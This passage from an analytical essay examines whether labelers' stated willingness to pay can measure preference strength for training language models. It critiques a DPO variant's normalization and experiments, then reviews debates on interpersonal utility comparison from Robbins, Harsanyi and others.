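To make the labelers comparable, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all values by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem requires the same constant for every prompt. Here the constant depends on the labeler, and each pair in the training data has only one labeler, so different prompts get different constants. If Nina labeled all the medical questions and Tom all the limericks, this step could reverse the result, just as rescaling from 0 to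 1 did.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more reasonable if each labeler gets a large random sample of the prompts, because differences in spread then mostly reflect the labelers and not the prompts. It still assumes that all labelers care equally strongly on average. ResponseRank avoids that assumption by comparing strengths only within groups, such as one labeler's choices, but these comparisons give no direct information about how strengths compare across labelers.

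Whitfill and Slocum say they don't have to combine different people's preferences because they are trying to satisfy only the developer's. But the labelers supply the amounts, and in a separate test their judgments matched about 67% of the time, which suggests that the labelers are an imperfect guide to any single preference.

### Training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum then changed the loss used in DPO. If g is the gap between the scores of the better and worse outputs, and w is the amount a labeler would pay for the improvement, the new loss is

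$$(g - w)^2$$

It is lowest when the gap equals the amount, so training can correct a gap for being too large as well as too small.

In their most convincing experiment, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could look at all the differences and say which model was better overall. The same labelers also chose the better output for each prompt and named an amount. Across 401 cases, training on the amounts favored the labeler's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Training on the amounts was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. These counts add up to more than 48, presumably because some labelers found the two models equally good and either choice counted as right.

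This is good evidence that people's stated amounts help predict how they make trade-offs between prompts. It can't show that amounts from different people are comparable, because each case tested one person's amounts against that same person's preference. Labelers may also have tried to be consistent with the amounts they had given.

In another experiment, a reward model supplied the exact strengths and also scored the results. Training on those strengths produced outputs with about 50% more average reward than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The experiment shows how useful accurate strengths could be, but it didn't test whether people can supply them.

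The final experiment used the real amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. The first five rows of the table show how often each method favored the output that people preferred. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
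| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, training on the amounts did better on expensive and substantive improvements and worse on style. But most of the figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers report no margins of error. The results also changed greatly with a setting that controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. With a lower value, training on amounts scored 65% across all pairs and DPO scored 50%. With a higher value, both scored 34%, which is worse than guessing. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for training on people's stated amounts.

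### What money measures

The price a person offers depends on their wealth as well as their preference. Most people would agree that giving up $100 is easier for a rich person than for a poor one, as Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) note in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. If Nina is a surgeon and Tom a student, Nina might offer $10 and Tom $1 for improvements that feel equally large to both. Dividing each person's offers by their standard deviation would correct for this if Nina offers ten times as much for everything. But it would make the same correction if Nina had no more money than Tom and cared ten times as much.

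Whitfill and Slocum also assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, however much they have already spent. This is plausible for a few cents, but not for a life-saving correction, where the amount someone can offer depends on what they own.

The price someone would pay for the better of two outputs can differ greatly from how much better it feels. Someone might find one limerick far funnier than another but pay only ten cents to get the funnier one. The same person might pay $1,000 to correct one digit in a dose. Price is arguably the better guide for choosing between models, but it also depends on whose interests the labeler has in mind. A labeler who doesn't have the illness being treated might pay nothing for the correct dose, or might imagine being the patient and pay a lot.

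The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research to argue that real and hypothetical amounts are not very different. If people doubled every amount, comparisons would still hold, because each stated dollar would represent half a real one. Uneven exaggeration would distort them, for example if people tripled what they would pay for safety because it sounds responsible but gave honest amounts for jokes.

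A researcher could rely less on these assumptions by using only the order of each person's amounts, as in Suppes and Winet's payment method. Nina's offers of $5 and $2 would be treated as a judgment that the first improvement is larger, and the researcher would fit a scale to many such judgments. Nina's scale would no longer depend on each dollar being worth the same, but its unit would again be arbitrary, so comparing it with Tom's would need another method.

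### Can one person's preference be stronger than another's?

Some economists and philosophers reject comparisons between people altogether. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued against them in the 1930s. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists came to accept his view that nobody can see into another person's mind. On this view, Nina's and Tom's scales have no common unit, and any total for the two is arbitrary.

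Harsanyi replies that we make such comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare concert ticket might give it to the friend who would enjoy the concert most. Harsanyi suggests that how much people enjoy something depends on their situation and on their psychological characteristics, including those that come from genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, a comparison between two people is an estimate based on those laws. We know the laws poorly, so we often make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful.

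This reply is persuasive for ordinary needs, like a patient's need for a correct dose. Harsanyi concedes that it works less well for some cultural tastes. If a group claims to love a very obscure kind of abstract art, an outsider may be unable to tell how much they really enjoy it. It may also be hard for an outsider to tell how strongly someone prefers one poem to another.

Harsanyi also points out that comparing preference differences across people requires being able to compare them within each person. If we can compare each of two improvements for Nina with one of Tom's, we can indirectly compare Nina's two improvements with each other. We therefore still need to test whether each person's judgments form a scale before comparing people.

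Choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of one person's utility differences, but not whether they are larger than another person's. Karni and Weymark explain that the standard axioms for gambles only restrict how a person ranks them. Multiplying all of Nina's utilities by ten would not change her choices.

Argenziano and Gilboa propose using the just noticeable difference as the common unit, an idea they trace to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. If person i's utility is uᵢ and the smallest difference they notice is δᵢ, the total is

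$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{\delta_i}$$

They derive this from the principle that when a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does, and a change too small for that person to notice should make no noticeable difference to society. One noticeable step for Nina then counts as much as one for Tom. The rule gives attractive results in some cases. For example, a disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between a parking space and a door, while other drivers may not, so the disabled driver gets more weight.

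Counting noticeable steps is less attractive for judging outputs. Suppose Tom is a poet who notices differences of 0.25, while Nina notices only differences of 1. Tom's preference for Q is then 4 noticeable steps and Nina's preference for P is 3, so Q wins. But Tom's ability to notice small differences in rhythm doesn't make the limerick more important. A Thurstonian or MLDS scale that uses each reader's own noise as the unit has the same problem, because it gives more weight to more consistent readers.

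The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the only way to compare preferences between people is to set the top of everyone's scale to 1 and the bottom to 0. He thought this method was unfair, and concluded that well-being can't consist in getting what one prefers. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman fails to show that this is the only method. As the example of Nina and Tom shows, the rule ignores how much each person has at stake. It can still seem fair in one way, because it gives everyone a scale of the same length, much as an election gives everyone one vote.

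Some annotation tasks avoid the deepest part of this disagreement. If Nina and Tom are both estimating how much a patient would benefit from a correct dose, they are trying to measure the same thing, so a difference in their units is an error that discussing shared examples could help correct. If they are reporting their own taste in limericks, neither has to be wrong, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give each reader.
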